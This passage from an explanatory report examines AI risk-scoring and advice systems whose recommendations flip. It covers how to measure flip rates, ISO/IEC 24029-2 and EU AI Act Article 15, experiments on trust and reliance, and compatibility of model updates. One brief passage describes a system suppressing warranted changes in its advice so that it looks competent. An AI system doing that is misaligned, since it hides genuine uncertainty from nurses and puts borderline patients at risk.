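Outcomes are easier to obtain because the hospital already has them, but a single outcome proves little. A patient with a 30% risk of deterioration usually does not deteriorate, and a call that prevents an emergency looks afterwards like a false alarm. Outcomes for groups of patients are more informative. Suppose that 3% of patients deteriorate within six hours of a call recommendation that the system withdrew within 15 minutes, and that 3% of similar patients deteriorate when the advice was "wait" throughout. The brief recommendations to call would then seem to carry no information. If the first figure were 9%, the switches would probably reflect a real difference in risk, and removing them could be dangerous. This comparison works only if the staff treated the two groups alike.

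A power-grid simulator offers a cleaner test because it can replay the same events with a different action. *Reinforcement Learning Based Power Grid Day-Ahead Planning and AI-Assisted Control* (2023) tested switching plans that an AI had designed for one forecast under different patterns of generation and demand. Over 75% of the actions still reduced congestion compared with doing nothing, though some would have needed further measures. A few made matters much worse, with potentially disastrous overloads.

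The same replay could help separate warranted flips from unwarranted ones. A flip had little justification if the old action still works about as well as the new one, but it was warranted if the old action would now overload a line. In the second case, a system that kept its advice for the sake of stability would have done harm. Hospitals cannot replay a patient's night, so they have to rely more on expert labels.

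### How many cases does a test need?

A test of 200 cases with 10 perturbed variants of each gives 2,000 comparisons. If 100 of them are flips, the flip rate is 5%.

If flips are independent of one another, the standard error is √(0.05 × 0.95 / 2,000), or about 0.0049. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, which gives 5% ± 1 percentage point.

But variants of one case are seldom independent, since a patient near the threshold may flip under almost any perturbation. In the extreme, ten of the 200 cases flip in all ten variants and the other 190 never flip. The test has then really observed 200 things, not 2,000. The standard error is √(0.05 × 0.95 / 200), or about 0.0154, and the estimate becomes 5% ± 3 points. (With so few flipping cases the interval should not be symmetric, and a better approximation gives about 2.7% to 9.0%.)

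Real tests usually fall between these extremes. With *m* variants per case and a correlation *ρ* between the results for two variants of the same case, the margin of error grows by a factor of

√(1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*).

With ten variants and a correlation of 0.3, the factor is about 1.9, and the margin is just under 2 points. A tester can calculate the standard error directly from the flip rates of the 200 individual cases, without estimating the correlation separately.

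Adding cases therefore helps more than adding variants per case. In the extreme example, 1,000 variants of each case would still leave a margin of 3 points, while 2,000 cases with one variant each would reduce it to 1. Even if none of 200 cases flips, the true share of cases that flip could still be about 1.5%, however many variants the tester tried. Tjhay and colleagues simulated up to 282,240 steps, but steps within an episode depend on one another, so the safe sample size for the margin of error is 35, the number of episodes. They report averages without intervals, and small differences between neighbouring rows of the first table may be due to chance.

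The flip rate also does not show how many patients are affected. In the extreme example, 5% of patients get advice that flips under every perturbation. If the same 100 flips were instead spread across 100 different cases, half of the patients would get advice that flips under some perturbation. In the first pattern, a few borderline patients need attention, while in the second, one particular perturbation may be responsible. A report should therefore give both the flip rate and the share of cases with at least one flip.

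The choice of test cases can affect the measured flip rate more than any of this. Suppose that a tenth of a hospital's patients are near the threshold and their recommendations flip 40% of the time, while recommendations for the rest flip 1% of the time. The hospital's flip rate is 4.9%, but a tester who fills half the test set with borderline cases will measure 20.5%. This is a sensible way to find faults faster, but the tester must weight the two groups by their real shares before quoting a rate for the hospital.

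### What the standard and the law require

The standard ISO/IEC 24029-2, *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023), defines stability as the extent to which a neural network's output stays the same when its inputs change. For a classifier, a stability criterion is met if a particular decision stays the same for every input in a stated domain. The domain might be all blood pressure readings within 5 mmHg of a patient's recorded value, with the other readings fixed.

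The standard covers formal methods, which try to prove mathematically that no input in the domain changes the decision, whereas a flip rate measures how often the decision changes. The result is a proof, a counterexample or no conclusion. A system fails if there is a single counterexample, however unlikely that input is in practice, so a system with a flip rate of 0.1% would fail just as one with a rate of 30% would. A hospital comparing two imperfect systems therefore also needs their flip rates.

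ISO/IEC 24029-2 pairs stability with sensitivity, the extent to which the output varies when the inputs change. Its notes connect stability with noise and sensitivity with informative changes, which is close to the distinction between unwarranted and warranted flips. (The note on sensitivity states that a more sensitive network is "less likely" to change its output when a change is informative, apparently a slip for "more likely".)

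The rules for a stability criterion require the user to state the domain, the possible outputs and the stability expected, but they set no acceptable flip rate. Tjhay and colleagues likewise note that the standard lacks performance metrics for such properties. The 2025 draft on statistical methods also leaves the thresholds to developers, but tells them to justify their choice and to keep checking the system against the same thresholds once it is in use.

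Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to achieve "an appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and to "perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle", according to the European Commission's *Article 15* page. They must also be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies. The instructions for use must declare the system's accuracy and the metrics used to measure it, but Article 15 does not require them to declare a flip rate, and it sets no limit on one.

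A retrained model can keep its accuracy and still reverse its advice for many patients, so consistent performance does not guarantee consistent advice. It is unclear whether a regulator would accept such a model as having an appropriate level of robustness. Under the Article, the Commission must encourage benchmarks and measurement methods, which could eventually settle the question.

Article 15 does not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the high-risk rules, partly because the technical standards were late. The rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include parts of critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the same dates. The amendment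 did not change the wording of Article 15, but it allows the Commission to limit how the Article applies to products whose own safety laws already give equivalent protection.

Systems in use before those dates generally come under the rules only if their design later changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A hospital that buys a scoring system before then will therefore have to negotiate its own limit on flips with the supplier. Tjhay and colleagues propose that developers and decision-makers set such thresholds together, but leave the method to future work.

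## What do changing recommendations do to operators' trust?

How many changes in recommendations a hospital should tolerate depends partly on how they affect the people who receive them. Experiments suggest that changing advice lowers trust, but usually less than wrong advice does. Most of this evidence comes from students reading weather forecasts, and very little from trained operators using AI.

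### Snow forecasts that change overnight

*The Impact of Weather Forecast Inconsistency on User Trust* (Burgeno and Joslyn, 2020) provides the closest controlled evidence. It examines whether weather forecasters are right to avoid revising their forecasts, and describes a windstorm in Washington State in October 2016. On Wednesday, forecasters warned of destructive winds on Saturday. By late Friday an extreme storm looked less likely, but they did not immediately downgrade the public forecast because they wanted to preserve trust. The winds were weaker than predicted, critics called the forecast a gross exaggeration, and the forecasters may have lost trust as a result.

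In the experiments, psychology students advised schools whether to close for snow. Each student played 24 weeks, advising a different school district each week. Students read a forecast on Monday for Wednesday's snowfall and a second one on Tuesday, then advised closing if they expected six inches or more. They started with 120 points. They lost 2 points each time they advised a school to close, and 6 if they advised it to stay open and six inches or more fell. They earned a dollar for every 4 points above 72, the score a student would get by always advising schools to close. Under these rules, closing is the better choice whenever the chance of six inches or more is above one in three.

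A new fictional forecaster took over every six weeks. Half of the forecasters kept Monday's forecast on Tuesday and half changed it. In both groups, Tuesday's forecast was exactly right in half of the weeks the researchers analysed. In the other half, it was two inches off and on the wrong side of the six-inch threshold. Each forecaster also had two extra weeks to disguise the pattern. Students rated their trust from 1 ("not at all") to 6 ("completely") after each forecast and again after learning how much snow fell.

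Only some revisions were flips, meaning that they crossed the threshold at which the advice reverses. A change from four inches to six crosses it, but a change from four to five does not. In experiment 1, revisions in accurate weeks were two inches and crossed the threshold, while those in inaccurate weeks were one inch and did not. In experiment 2, all revisions were two inches, but those in inaccurate weeks still did not cross it, for example going from three inches to five. In experiment 3, every revision crossed it. To arrange this, the researchers had to let Monday's forecast match the outcome in inaccurate weeks, so a forecaster might predict four inches, change to six, and then see four inches fall.

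| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students analysed | 363 | 162 | 158 |
| Revisions that crossed six inches | Accurate weeks only | Accurate weeks only | All |
| Trust: unchanged / revised forecasts | 3.21 / 3.07 | 3.32 / 3.12 | 3.40 / 3.05 |
| Effect of revising (*d*) | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.61 |
| Trust: accurate / inaccurate forecasts | 3.35 / 2.93 | 3.42 / 3.03 | 3.45 / 3.00 |
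| Effect of inaccuracy (*d*) | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.79 |
| Trust: revised and accurate | 3.25 | 3.29 | 3.21 |
| Trust: unchanged and inaccurate | 2.96 | 3.10 | 3.11 |

The table uses the ratings students gave after learning the outcome. Cohen's *d* is a difference divided by the spread of the data. The published values are more useful for comparing the two effects than for judging their absolute size, because dividing the differences in experiment 1 by the ordinary spread of ratings gives only about 0.16 and 0.5.

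Burgeno and Joslyn found that inaccuracy reduced trust more than inconsistency (revising the advice) did in all three experiments. In experiment 1, inaccuracy reduced trust by 0.42 points and inconsistency by 0.14. The difference was smallest in experiment 3, where every revision reversed the advice and the reductions were 0.45 and 0.35.

However, the threshold crossings may not fully explain the larger effect. The accurate weeks used the same snowfall figures in all three experiments, but revising reduced trust in those weeks by 0.20 points in experiment 1, 0.25 in experiment 2 and 0.49 in experiment 3. Perhaps students in experiment 3 reacted more strongly because the revising forecasters flipped in every analysed week instead of every other one. But if this had damaged the forecasters' reputation, trust should have fallen over their six weeks, and it generally did not. Each experiment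 also had different students, so some of the increase could be chance.

The last two rows matter most for a forecaster who has better information on Tuesday. Students trusted a forecast that changed and proved right more than one that stayed the same and proved wrong. The difference was statistically significant in the first two experiments but not in the third. In every experiment, students had the least trust in forecasts that changed and proved wrong, with averages between 2.89 and 2.96.

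### Two sources that disagree

A nurse can also receive conflicting advice all at once, for example from two monitoring systems. Su, Burgeno and Joslyn (2021) studied this kind of conflict in snow forecasts in *The Effects of Consistency among Simultaneous Forecasts on Weather-Related Decisions*. They gave 349 students a similar task with the same payoffs, but showed them two forecasters' predictions side by side. When the forecasters disagreed, their predictions were two inches apart and on opposite sides of the threshold.

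The researchers analysed trust in one of the two forecasters. Before students knew the outcome, disagreement between the forecasters lowered that trust from 3.11 to 2.95. It lowered students' confidence in their own decision more, from 3.27 to 2.93. Once they knew the outcome, disagreement no longer had a significant overall effect on trust, but accuracy had a very large one, with trust averaging 3.51 when the forecaster was right and 2.40 when it was wrong. After an error, students trusted the forecaster slightly more if the other had disagreed (2.49) than if both had made the same mistake (2.31). Su and colleagues suggest that the disagreement had prepared students for an error, which then seemed less serious.

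A forecaster who predicts four inches on Monday and changes that to six on Tuesday has certainly been wrong at least once, whereas when two forecasters disagree, one of them may have been right all along. People also combine successive forecasts differently from simultaneous ones. Students who saw two forecasts at once gave estimates close to the average, with slightly more weight on the higher figure, but those who saw successive forecasts mostly replaced the old one with the new. In Burgeno and Joslyn's first experiment, an extra inch in Tuesday's forecast raised students' estimates by 0.83 inches, compared with only 0.11 inches for an extra inch in Monday's.

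Replacing a weather forecast in this way makes sense because a later one usually draws on newer data. After an unwarranted flip, however, the new recommendation is no better than the old one, as when the patient is the same at 10:05 as at 10:00 but the cuff has read low. A nurse who can see this may lose more trust than the students did, because the students could reasonably assume that the forecaster had learned something overnight.

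### Why a flip might lower trust

One explanation is that people read consistency as a sign of skill. Falk and Zimmermann (2017) set out this idea in an economic model in *Consistency as a Signal of Skills* and tested it in a simple experiment. They found that people associate consistency with skill and value it in others.

Inferring low skill from a changed recommendation is often reasonable. Suppose a skilled adviser is right 90% of the time and an unskilled one 60%, and each looks at the same two-option case twice, with independent errors. The skilled adviser's answers will differ 18% of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1), and the unskilled adviser's 48% of the time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4). If an operator initially thinks an adviser is equally likely to be skilled or unskilled, one flip should lower the estimated chance of skill from 50% to 27% (0.18 / (0.18 + 0.48)). Two matching answers should raise it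 only to 61%, so a flip is stronger evidence than a repeated answer in this example.

This reasoning fails if the adviser can repeat the first answer regardless. Falk and Zimmermann also found that people have an incentive to act consistently because others value consistency. A developer who wants a product to look competent has the same incentive to suppress changes in its advice, even when they are warranted.

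The snow experiments only partly support the skill explanation. If people used consistency mainly to judge skill, it should matter most before they know the outcome, when they have little other evidence of skill. Burgeno and Joslyn expected this but found slightly smaller effects before the outcome than after it. They suggest that the outcome reveals a further error. When the forecast changes from four inches to six and six inches fall, students learn that the first forecast was wrong. The apparent effect of inconsistency may therefore be partly an effect of inaccuracy.

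Flips may also lower trust by making a system less predictable. In *Subjective consistency increases trust*, Nowak, Biesaga and colleagues (2023) argue that inconsistent information makes it harder to anticipate what someone will do and takes more effort to process. In their first experiment, people rated how much they would trust someone described by an adjective and a noun, and a separate group rated how well the words fitted together. Descriptions that fitted together better received higher trust ratings, even after accounting for what people thought of each word separately. However, inconsistency here meant defying a stereotype, as in "slim cook". Nowak and colleagues distinguish this from constancy in behaviour, so their results are only indirect evidence about flips.

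In *Trust in automation. Part II*, Muir and Moray (1996) studied people supervising a simulated industrial process. Any sign of incompetence in the automation significantly reduced their trust, even when it did not affect the system's overall performance. A nurse might likewise see a recommendation that flips between two almost equally good actions as a sign of incompetence.

Predictability may also matter more as operators gain experience. *Does automation trust evolve from a leap of faith?* reports two attempts to replicate Muir and Moray's work with a simulated pasteurising plant. In both, the best early predictor of people's trust was how dependable they thought the system was, and predictability became important later. If nurses are similar, a short experiment with beginners could miss part of the damage that flips do over months of use.

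Changing recommendations also make operators repeat their checks. If a nurse takes three minutes to re-examine a patient and the chart whenever the recommendation changes, six changes in an hour take up 18 minutes for one patient whose condition has not changed. She may start to resent the system or stop checking. The snow experiments could not measure this extra work because the students had nothing to check except the forecasts.

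### Experiments with AI advice

Few experiments vary how often an AI changes its advice while keeping its accuracy the same. A controlled test would compare two systems that end each case with the same recommendation, only one of which changes its recommendation along the way. In the closest studies, researchers instead change the style of the answers, show several answers at once, or ask people how they think they would react.

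*User Perceptions of Response Inconsistency and Trust in AI-Assisted Learning* (2026) is an example of the first kind. In this study, 31 graduate students answered verbal reasoning questions with help from what looked like a chatbot but was a simulation run by the researchers. Its replies varied between standard, lengthy, unstructured and ambiguous styles. Students who noticed more inconsistency reported more damage to their trust (a rank correlation of 0.617, where 1 would mean that the two rankings match exactly) and felt that they had learned less. However, neither their trust nor their sense of learning correlated with how many questions they got right.

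These results show that people connect inconsistency with a loss of trust, but not that one caused the other. Both measures came from the same survey, so a student who disliked the chatbot might have given it bad marks for everything. In addition, the form of the replies varied, and an ambiguous or badly organised answer can be irritating even if it's the only one a person sees.

*The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity on Trust* (2025) tested whether showing users several responses to a question, instead of one, changed how they perceived the system, and found no statistically significant effect. Some users said they checked the responses against each other, and disagreement did not always lower their opinion of the system. They welcomed disagreement more when they had asked for advice, perhaps because they expected a personal question to have more than one good answer.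 A nurse deciding whether to call the response team is less likely to welcome it.

*I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (2024) surveyed people on whether they would still trust a language model's other answers if it answered the same question inconsistently. The study describes the effect on trust as moderate and fixable, and much smaller than the effect of a model being confused about its own identity. But people don't always predict their reactions well, and a hypothetical contradiction has no consequences for them.

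Users of a chatbot may not notice its contradictions, because someone who asks a question once sees only one answer, whereas a monitoring screen shows the nurse every flip. *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild* (2026) put 270 questions about online security and privacy to five recent models, ten times each. Depending on the model, the ten answers were consistent for 89.6% to 97.4% of the questions. When asked whether the secure web protocol HTTPS makes a site safe, one model gave different answers in two runs, first that HTTPS guarantees both encryption and the site's domain, then that it guarantees only encryption. Both answers scored highly for quality. The study suggests that such contradictions could leave users unsure whether to act, but did not test this.

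The weather experiments remain the main guide to how changing recommendations affect trained operators' trust. Revisions probably lower their trust too, since they lowered trust in all three experiments on successive forecasts. The size of the effect is much less certain.

The students were about 19 or 20 years old, with small sums at stake and no professional knowledge to help them judge a forecast. Their forecasters were also inaccurate, with Tuesday's forecast on the correct side of the threshold in only 16 of 24 weeks, counting the extra weeks. Average trust was around 3 out of 6, so an operator who starts with high trust in an accurate system has more trust to lose. In experiments 1 and 3, revising the forecast reduced trust significantly more when it was accurate than when it was not.

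A student saw at most one revision before each decision, whereas a monitoring system can change its recommendation several times an hour. Students also learned the outcome within moments, but a nurse may wait hours for it, or never find out whether a patient would have deteriorated without the treatment that followed a call.

Finally, the forecasts told students how much snow to expect and left them to decide what to do. Burgeno and Joslyn warn that people may tolerate changes in advice less well than changes in a forecast, but say that experiments have yet to test this. They cite research after Hurricane Katrina which found that conflicting evacuation orders contributed to some people's failure to leave. The students, by contrast, responded to changing forecasts by taking more precautions. The Katrina evidence comes from interviews, though, and the disaster had many other causes.

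### From trust to reliance

Lower trust matters most if it changes what operators do. Lee and See argue that trust guides reliance when people cannot fully understand an automated system, which is usually true of a nurse using a risk score. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) tested medical doctors on invented patients and found some evidence that trust and reliance move together.

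Each doctor worked through 30 cases, choosing one of four diagnoses. They first answered alone, then saw the AI's diagnosis and stated confidence before giving a final answer. After learning the correct diagnosis, they rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. In cases where their first answer differed from the AI's, doctors rejected 68% of the AI's correct diagnoses when their trust was low, compared with 40% otherwise. In these cases, they also accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses when their trust was high, compared with 8% when it was lower.

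The researchers did not assign doctors to high or low trust, so something else could explain part of the difference. A doctor who is confident in her own judgement might both trust the AI less and reject more of its advice. The AI gave only one diagnosis per case, so flips did not cause the low trust. The study therefore supports the claim that trust affects reliance, but it provides no evidence that flips affect trust.

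Rejecting so much correct advice was also more reasonable than it sounds. The simulated AI was right in 71% of cases and doctors working alone in 74%. Because the AI's errors were random, it was right and the doctor wrong in about 18% of cases (0.71 × 0.26), while the doctor was right and the AI wrong in about 21% (0.29 × 0.74). In another 5%, both were wrong but chose different diagnoses. When the two disagreed, the AI was therefore right only about 41% of the time. Doctors could still do better than reject all its advice by using the AI's stated confidence.

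*Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* (Fike, Wang and Bashir, 2026) reviewed six studies and concluded that when people report less trust in AI, their reliance on it does not consistently fall as much. The conclusion is plausible but has a narrow basis, because only one of the six, by Klingbeil and colleagues (2024), deliberately introduced AI errors. In that experiment, people's trust ratings fell somewhat, but they still relied too much on the advice. In another, describing a decision as risky affected people's stated trust in AI more than their actions.

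A similar pattern appears in *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy*, which measures reliance by how far people move from their own estimate towards the advice. If someone first guesses 100, the machine advises 200 and the final answer is 150, the weight of advice is 0.5. When a previously very reliable machine gave an implausible recommendation, the average weight fell only from 0.593 to 0.499, a barely significant difference.

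Trust can have no measurable effect on reliance. In *Perceptual judgments are resistant to the advisor's perceived level of trustworthiness*, people's decisions in a visual judgement task matched the advice of a trustworthy adviser 78.3% of the time and that of an untrustworthy one 79.2%. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), a study of how people choose between AI advisers, cites earlier work in which inconsistent AI advice still influenced people's moral judgements.

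The doctors may have differed because they could rely on their training. A person with no strong view of her own has little to lose by following an adviser she distrusts. If so, flips would reduce reliance most among experienced nurses, and a new nurse might keep following advice she no longer believes. A hospital could test this by comparing how often nurses act on a call recommendation after a run of flips and after a steady period, for patients with similar scores.

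### When a flip is a useful warning

Operators can be right to lose some trust in a recommendation that changes. Students in the snow experiments treated revised forecasts and disagreements between forecasters as signs of uncertainty. In Burgeno and Joslyn's first experiment, the range of snowfall that would not have surprised them was 3.53 inches wide after a revision and 3.35 without one. The range was 3.18 inches wide when two forecasters disagreed and 2.71 when they agreed.

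Students also made more cautious decisions. In experiment 2, when Tuesday's forecast was four inches, they advised closing 23% of the time if Monday's forecast had been different and 9% if it had been the same. Monday's forecast was two inches lower as often as it was two inches higher, so higher forecasts alone cannot explain the difference. When Tuesday's forecast was seven inches, students advised closing more than 90% of the time either way. With two simultaneous forecasts, disagreement raised the share of students' decisions that favored closing from 57% to 63%.

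In these experiments, the forecasters' records gave no reason for the caution, because the researchers had made revised and unchanged forecasts right equally often. In a real monitoring system, however, a flip usually carries information. In the earlier example of a hospital with a flip rate of 4.9%, the advice for the borderline tenth of patients flips in 40% of comparisons, which accounts for 4 of the 4.9 percentage points. If the nurse sees a flip, the chance that the patient is borderline therefore rises from 10% to about 82%, so it makes sense for her to look at that patient again.

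The warning is crude, though. It shows that the score is close to the system's threshold, which may not be where calling and waiting are equally good. A borderline patient's advice also stays the same in 60% of comparisons, so the warning often doesn't appear. Showing the nurse how close the score is would give her the same information without reversing the advice. But if a designer suppresses the flips without replacing them, a borderline patient will look as clear-cut as any other.

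People can also trust steady advice more than it deserves. Before students in experiment 3 learned the outcome, they gave unchanged forecasts an average trust rating of 3.33 and revised ones 3.01, though both were equally likely to be wrong. Learning the outcome soon reduced some of this misplaced trust, but operators do not always learn the outcome.

People can go on following bad advice if they don't learn the correct answers. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people discuss reasoning questions with a language model that argued for a preset answer. With some participants the model had always argued for the right answer, and with others for the wrong one. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, the helpful model later persuaded them 67% of the time and the unhelpful one 21%. When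 they did not, the helpful model persuaded them 38% of the time and the unhelpful one 48%.

Jones and colleagues varied whether the model was right, not whether it gave the same answer to an unchanged question, so their experiments do not measure the effect of flips. They do show that people can judge an adviser badly when they never learn the right answer. In *Preferences for advisor agreement and accuracy*, people without this feedback tended to choose advisers who had agreed with them more often. A system that kept confirming a nurse's first impressions might therefore gain her trust even if it was inaccurate. If the system changed its recommendation for a patient whose condition had not changed, she would at least know that one of the two recommendations was wrong.

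Ideally, a flip would make the nurse more careful with that patient without lowering her trust in the system's advice about the next one. Burgeno and Joslyn's results suggest this may be possible. In 23 of the 24 blocks of six weeks, trust did not change significantly from week to week, and they took this as a sign that students blamed the individual forecast rather than the forecaster. But the result may not hold for a nurse who works with the same system for years, because the six simulated weeks passed in a few minutes.

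## What happens when an update breaks what operators have learned?

Nurses who use a scoring system for months learn where it goes wrong. Suppose the system relies heavily on heart rate, so it underestimates the risk of patients whose medicines slow the heart. The nurses learn to examine those patients themselves, whatever the system recommends. Then the hospital installs a version that relies on breathing rate instead. The new version is right more often, but it underestimates the risk of patients on opioids, which slow breathing. The nurses keep double-checking the heart patients, even though the system's advice for them is now sound, and follow its advice for patients on opioids without checking.

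Suppose the old version gave wrong advice for 50 patients in 1,000, all on heart medicines, and the nurses caught every mistake. The new version gives wrong advice for 20 in 1,000, all on opioids, and the nurses catch none. Accuracy has risen from 95% to 98%, but the number of mistakes that reach patients has risen from 0 to 20 per 1,000. The percentages come from a similar example in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019). In that example, a doctor has learned to rely on a system's advice about elderly patients, and an update moves the errors to those patients.

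The nurses may never see a recommendation change, because each patient gets one steady recommendation. Only someone who ran the old and new versions on the same patient would know that the advice had changed.

### A game with an unreliable assistant

Bansal and colleagues tested the effect of such updates with an online game. Workers hired through Amazon Mechanical Turk inspected 150 objects on an imaginary assembly line with the help of an AI named Marvin. Marvin labelled each object, such as a blue square, as defective or not defective. The player could accept the label, which earned 4 cents if it was right and lost 16 cents if it was wrong, or press "compute", which always gave the right answer but earned nothing.

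The researchers assigned the true labels at random, so players couldn't learn to spot defective objects themselves, only to predict when Marvin would fail. Its errors followed a pattern, such as failing on blue squares. Marvin was right 80% of the time at first, so accepting every recommendation earned nothing on average (0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 16 = 0), and players could make money only by learning the pattern.

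After 75 objects, Marvin's accuracy rose to 85%. For one group, the error pattern stayed the same. A second group received a compatible update, which introduced no new errors. For example, Marvin might now fail only on small blue squares. A third group received an incompatible update, after which Marvin failed on some objects it used to get right.

The compatible update raised the team's score, but the incompatible one lowered it below the score of teams whose Marvin had not changed, even though the new Marvin was more accurate. Scores fell after the incompatible update and then levelled off again as players learned the new pattern.

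The fall can be so large because of the game's payoffs. The table shows average earnings calculated from the rules of the game, not measured in the experiment. It assumes that blue squares make up 20% of objects and that the incompatible update introduces new errors only on other objects.

| What the player does | Marvin | Cents per object |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything except blue squares | Before the update | 3.2 |
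| Accepts everything except blue squares | After the compatible update | 3.2 |
| Accepts everything except blue squares | After the incompatible update | 0.2 |
| Accepts everything | After either update | 1.0 |
| Knows the new pattern | After either update | 3.4 |

After the incompatible update, a player who applied the old lesson would earn less than one who had learned nothing and accepted every label. A player who learns the new pattern earns only 0.2 cents more per object than before the update. With 75 objects left, the player would have to learn it within the first four to earn more in total than without the update. If learning took 40 objects, that would happen only after 640. The experiment therefore shows that moving the errors has a cost, but a game this short could hardly show the benefit of an update that people use for years.

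A nurse would probably take much longer to relearn than a player did. Players, like the students who read snow forecasts, learned each result immediately, but a nurse often does not. Marvin also made about 11 errors in the last 75 rounds, while a system that is 98% accurate would make that many in about 560 cases.

Seeing an AI make one obvious mistake may do little to change how people respond to its next recommendation. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), participants estimated probabilities and could revise them after an AI recommendation. The researchers identified cases where a participant was nearly certain, the AI disagreed and the participant barely changed their estimate, which suggests that the AI seemed plainly wrong. On the next task, participants revised their estimates in 10.7% of cases, compared with 22.0% at other times. Most of this gap came from differences between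 people and tasks, and adjusting for them reduced it to 0.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant.

These results concern how readily people follow the next recommendation, but a nurse needs to know which patients to check. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026) also uses an overall measure. Its 240 participants saw whether an AI was correct on each of ten trials in three kinds of task, and after each trial they rated how likely the AI was to be correct in future.

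### The compatibility score

Bansal and colleagues define the compatibility score of an update as the share of the old model's correct cases that the new model also gets right:

*C* = (cases both models get right) / (cases the old model gets right).

In the earlier example, an update raises accuracy from 90% to 91%. If the two models never make a mistake on the same case, the new model's 90 mistakes per 1,000 cases all fall among the 900 the old model got right. The score is 810 / 900 = 0.90, the lowest possible for these accuracies. If the new model makes no new mistakes, the score is 1. Unlike with churn, cases that the update corrects don't affect the score.

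An update with a high score can still be unsafe. In the opening example, the new version keeps 930 of the old version's 950 correct answers, for a score of about 0.98, yet all 20 new mistakes reach patients. If those mistakes had been among the heart patients, whom the nurses examine anyway, the score would have been the same, but the nurses could have caught every one. Bansal and colleagues therefore also define a locally compatible update, which makes no new mistakes on cases where a particular user trusts the system. A hospital could approximate this by calculating the score only for the kinds of patient for whom its nurses usually follow the system's advice without checking.

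To see how compatible ordinary updates are, the researchers trained one model on 200 examples and another on 5,000, and averaged the results of 500 runs. The table gives each model's AUC, the chance that the model ranks a random case with the outcome above a random case without it.

| Prediction | Logistic regression: AUC, old to new | Score | Neural network: AUC, old to new | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
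| Reoffending | 0.68 to 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.59 to 0.73 | 0.53 |
| Failure to repay a loan | 0.72 to 0.77 | 0.66 | 0.70 to 0.80 | 0.63 |
| Death in hospital | 0.68 to 0.77 | 0.40 | 0.71 to 0.84 | 0.76 |

*Updates in Human-AI Teams* (2019), the longer paper on the same work, concludes that current machine learning algorithms do not produce compatible updates. But the scores probably exaggerate the problem for a hospital, because the first models had so little training data. If accuracy does not fall, a score of 0.40 is possible only when the old model was right in at most 62.5% of cases. For example, if the old model gets 625 of 1,000 cases right and the new model keeps only 250 of those, the new model must correct all 375 of the old model's errors to be as accurate. Few hospitals would use a model with accuracy that low. The small updates that Watson-Daniels and colleagues tested changed at most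 2.9% of a standard network's predictions.

### Penalising new mistakes

Training normally minimises a loss, *L*, which is larger the less probability the model gave to what actually happened. Bansal and colleagues add a second term, which they call dissonance:

new loss = *L* + *λD*,

where *D* equals *L* if the old model got the case right and 0 if it did not. The developer chooses *λ*, the weight of the penalty. Suppose a patient deteriorated and the new model had given this a probability of 0.40. The ordinary loss is −ln 0.40, or about 0.92. With *λ* = 2, the loss stays at 0.92 if the old model also missed the deterioration, but rises to 2.75 if the old model predicted it.

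The method thus counts the old model's correct cases three times as heavily as its mistakes. Compatibility can therefore reduce accuracy, because training gives relatively less weight to the old model's mistakes, which are the cases where the new model could improve. Bansal and colleagues found this trade-off in all three domains. Over roughly the first half of the range, developers could generally gain compatibility without losing much accuracy, but after that the loss became more evident.

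They also tried training the new model to match the old one's scores, as in distillation, either on all cases or only on those the old model got right. The penalty on new mistakes gave the best trade-off in all three domains. Matching scores worked less well because the old model, trained on 200 examples, had unreliable scores even where its answers were correct.

The experiment on retraining involved no operators, and the game used error patterns that the researchers had designed. It remains unclear how much raising the score from, say, 0.70 to 0.80 would help anyone. Operators might struggle to benefit from the improvement if the remaining new mistakes followed no pattern they could recognise.

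The penalty also requires a record of which answers were right. Hatherley (2025) points out in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* that medicine has no universally agreed definition of sepsis or diagnostic test for it. A sepsis model's score would depend on which definition the hospital adopted.

### Tailoring the update to one user

The same update can help one operator and mislead another, since each sees different cases. Martinez, Gal and colleagues (2020), in *Personalization in Human-AI Teams*, imagine a doctor who specialises in moles on the face. An update raises the accuracy of a skin cancer system from 70% to 90% overall but lowers it to 60% on faces. If the doctor notices, she may stop trusting a system that is now better everywhere else. Otherwise, she will accept more wrong answers about faces.

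Their method gives extra weight to cases from one user's history, in the ordinary loss, the penalty on new mistakes, or both. They trained eight personalised versions for each user and chose the one with the best trade-off between compatibility and accuracy on held-out records from that user. In tests on four datasets, the area under the trade-off curve improved by about 20% on average and by more than 300% for one user.

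Gains varied widely around the average. Among the ten users whose results the paper lists from a dataset about school exercises, the median gain was just under 10%, and three users ended up slightly worse off. Users whose records differed most from everyone else's tended to gain the most. These users were students whose answers the model was predicting, not operators receiving its advice, and nobody in the study had to react to an update.

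Personal versions could cause conflicts in a hospital. Two nurses could get opposite recommendations for the same patient at the same time, and a nurse starting a shift would take over a plan that her own version might not recommend. Using one version per ward would avoid most of these conflicts but lose some of the benefit of personal versions.

### When only the explanations change

Wang and Yin (2023), in *Watch Out for Updates*, found that a noticeable update does not necessarily change how much people rely on an AI. They asked Mechanical Turk workers to judge whether mushrooms were poisonous, a subject most people know little about, or whether borrowers would fail to repay loans, where most people have some idea of which factors matter. An AI gave the workers recommendations with explanations. Halfway through, the researchers updated the model. How closely the new explanations resembled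 the old ones varied by group, but every group received the same recommendations.

Participants noticed the new explanations. In the loan task, their stated trust and satisfaction changed depending on whether the new explanations fitted common beliefs about loans better or worse than the old ones. But Wang and Yin found no reliable evidence in either task that participants changed how often they adopted the recommendations.

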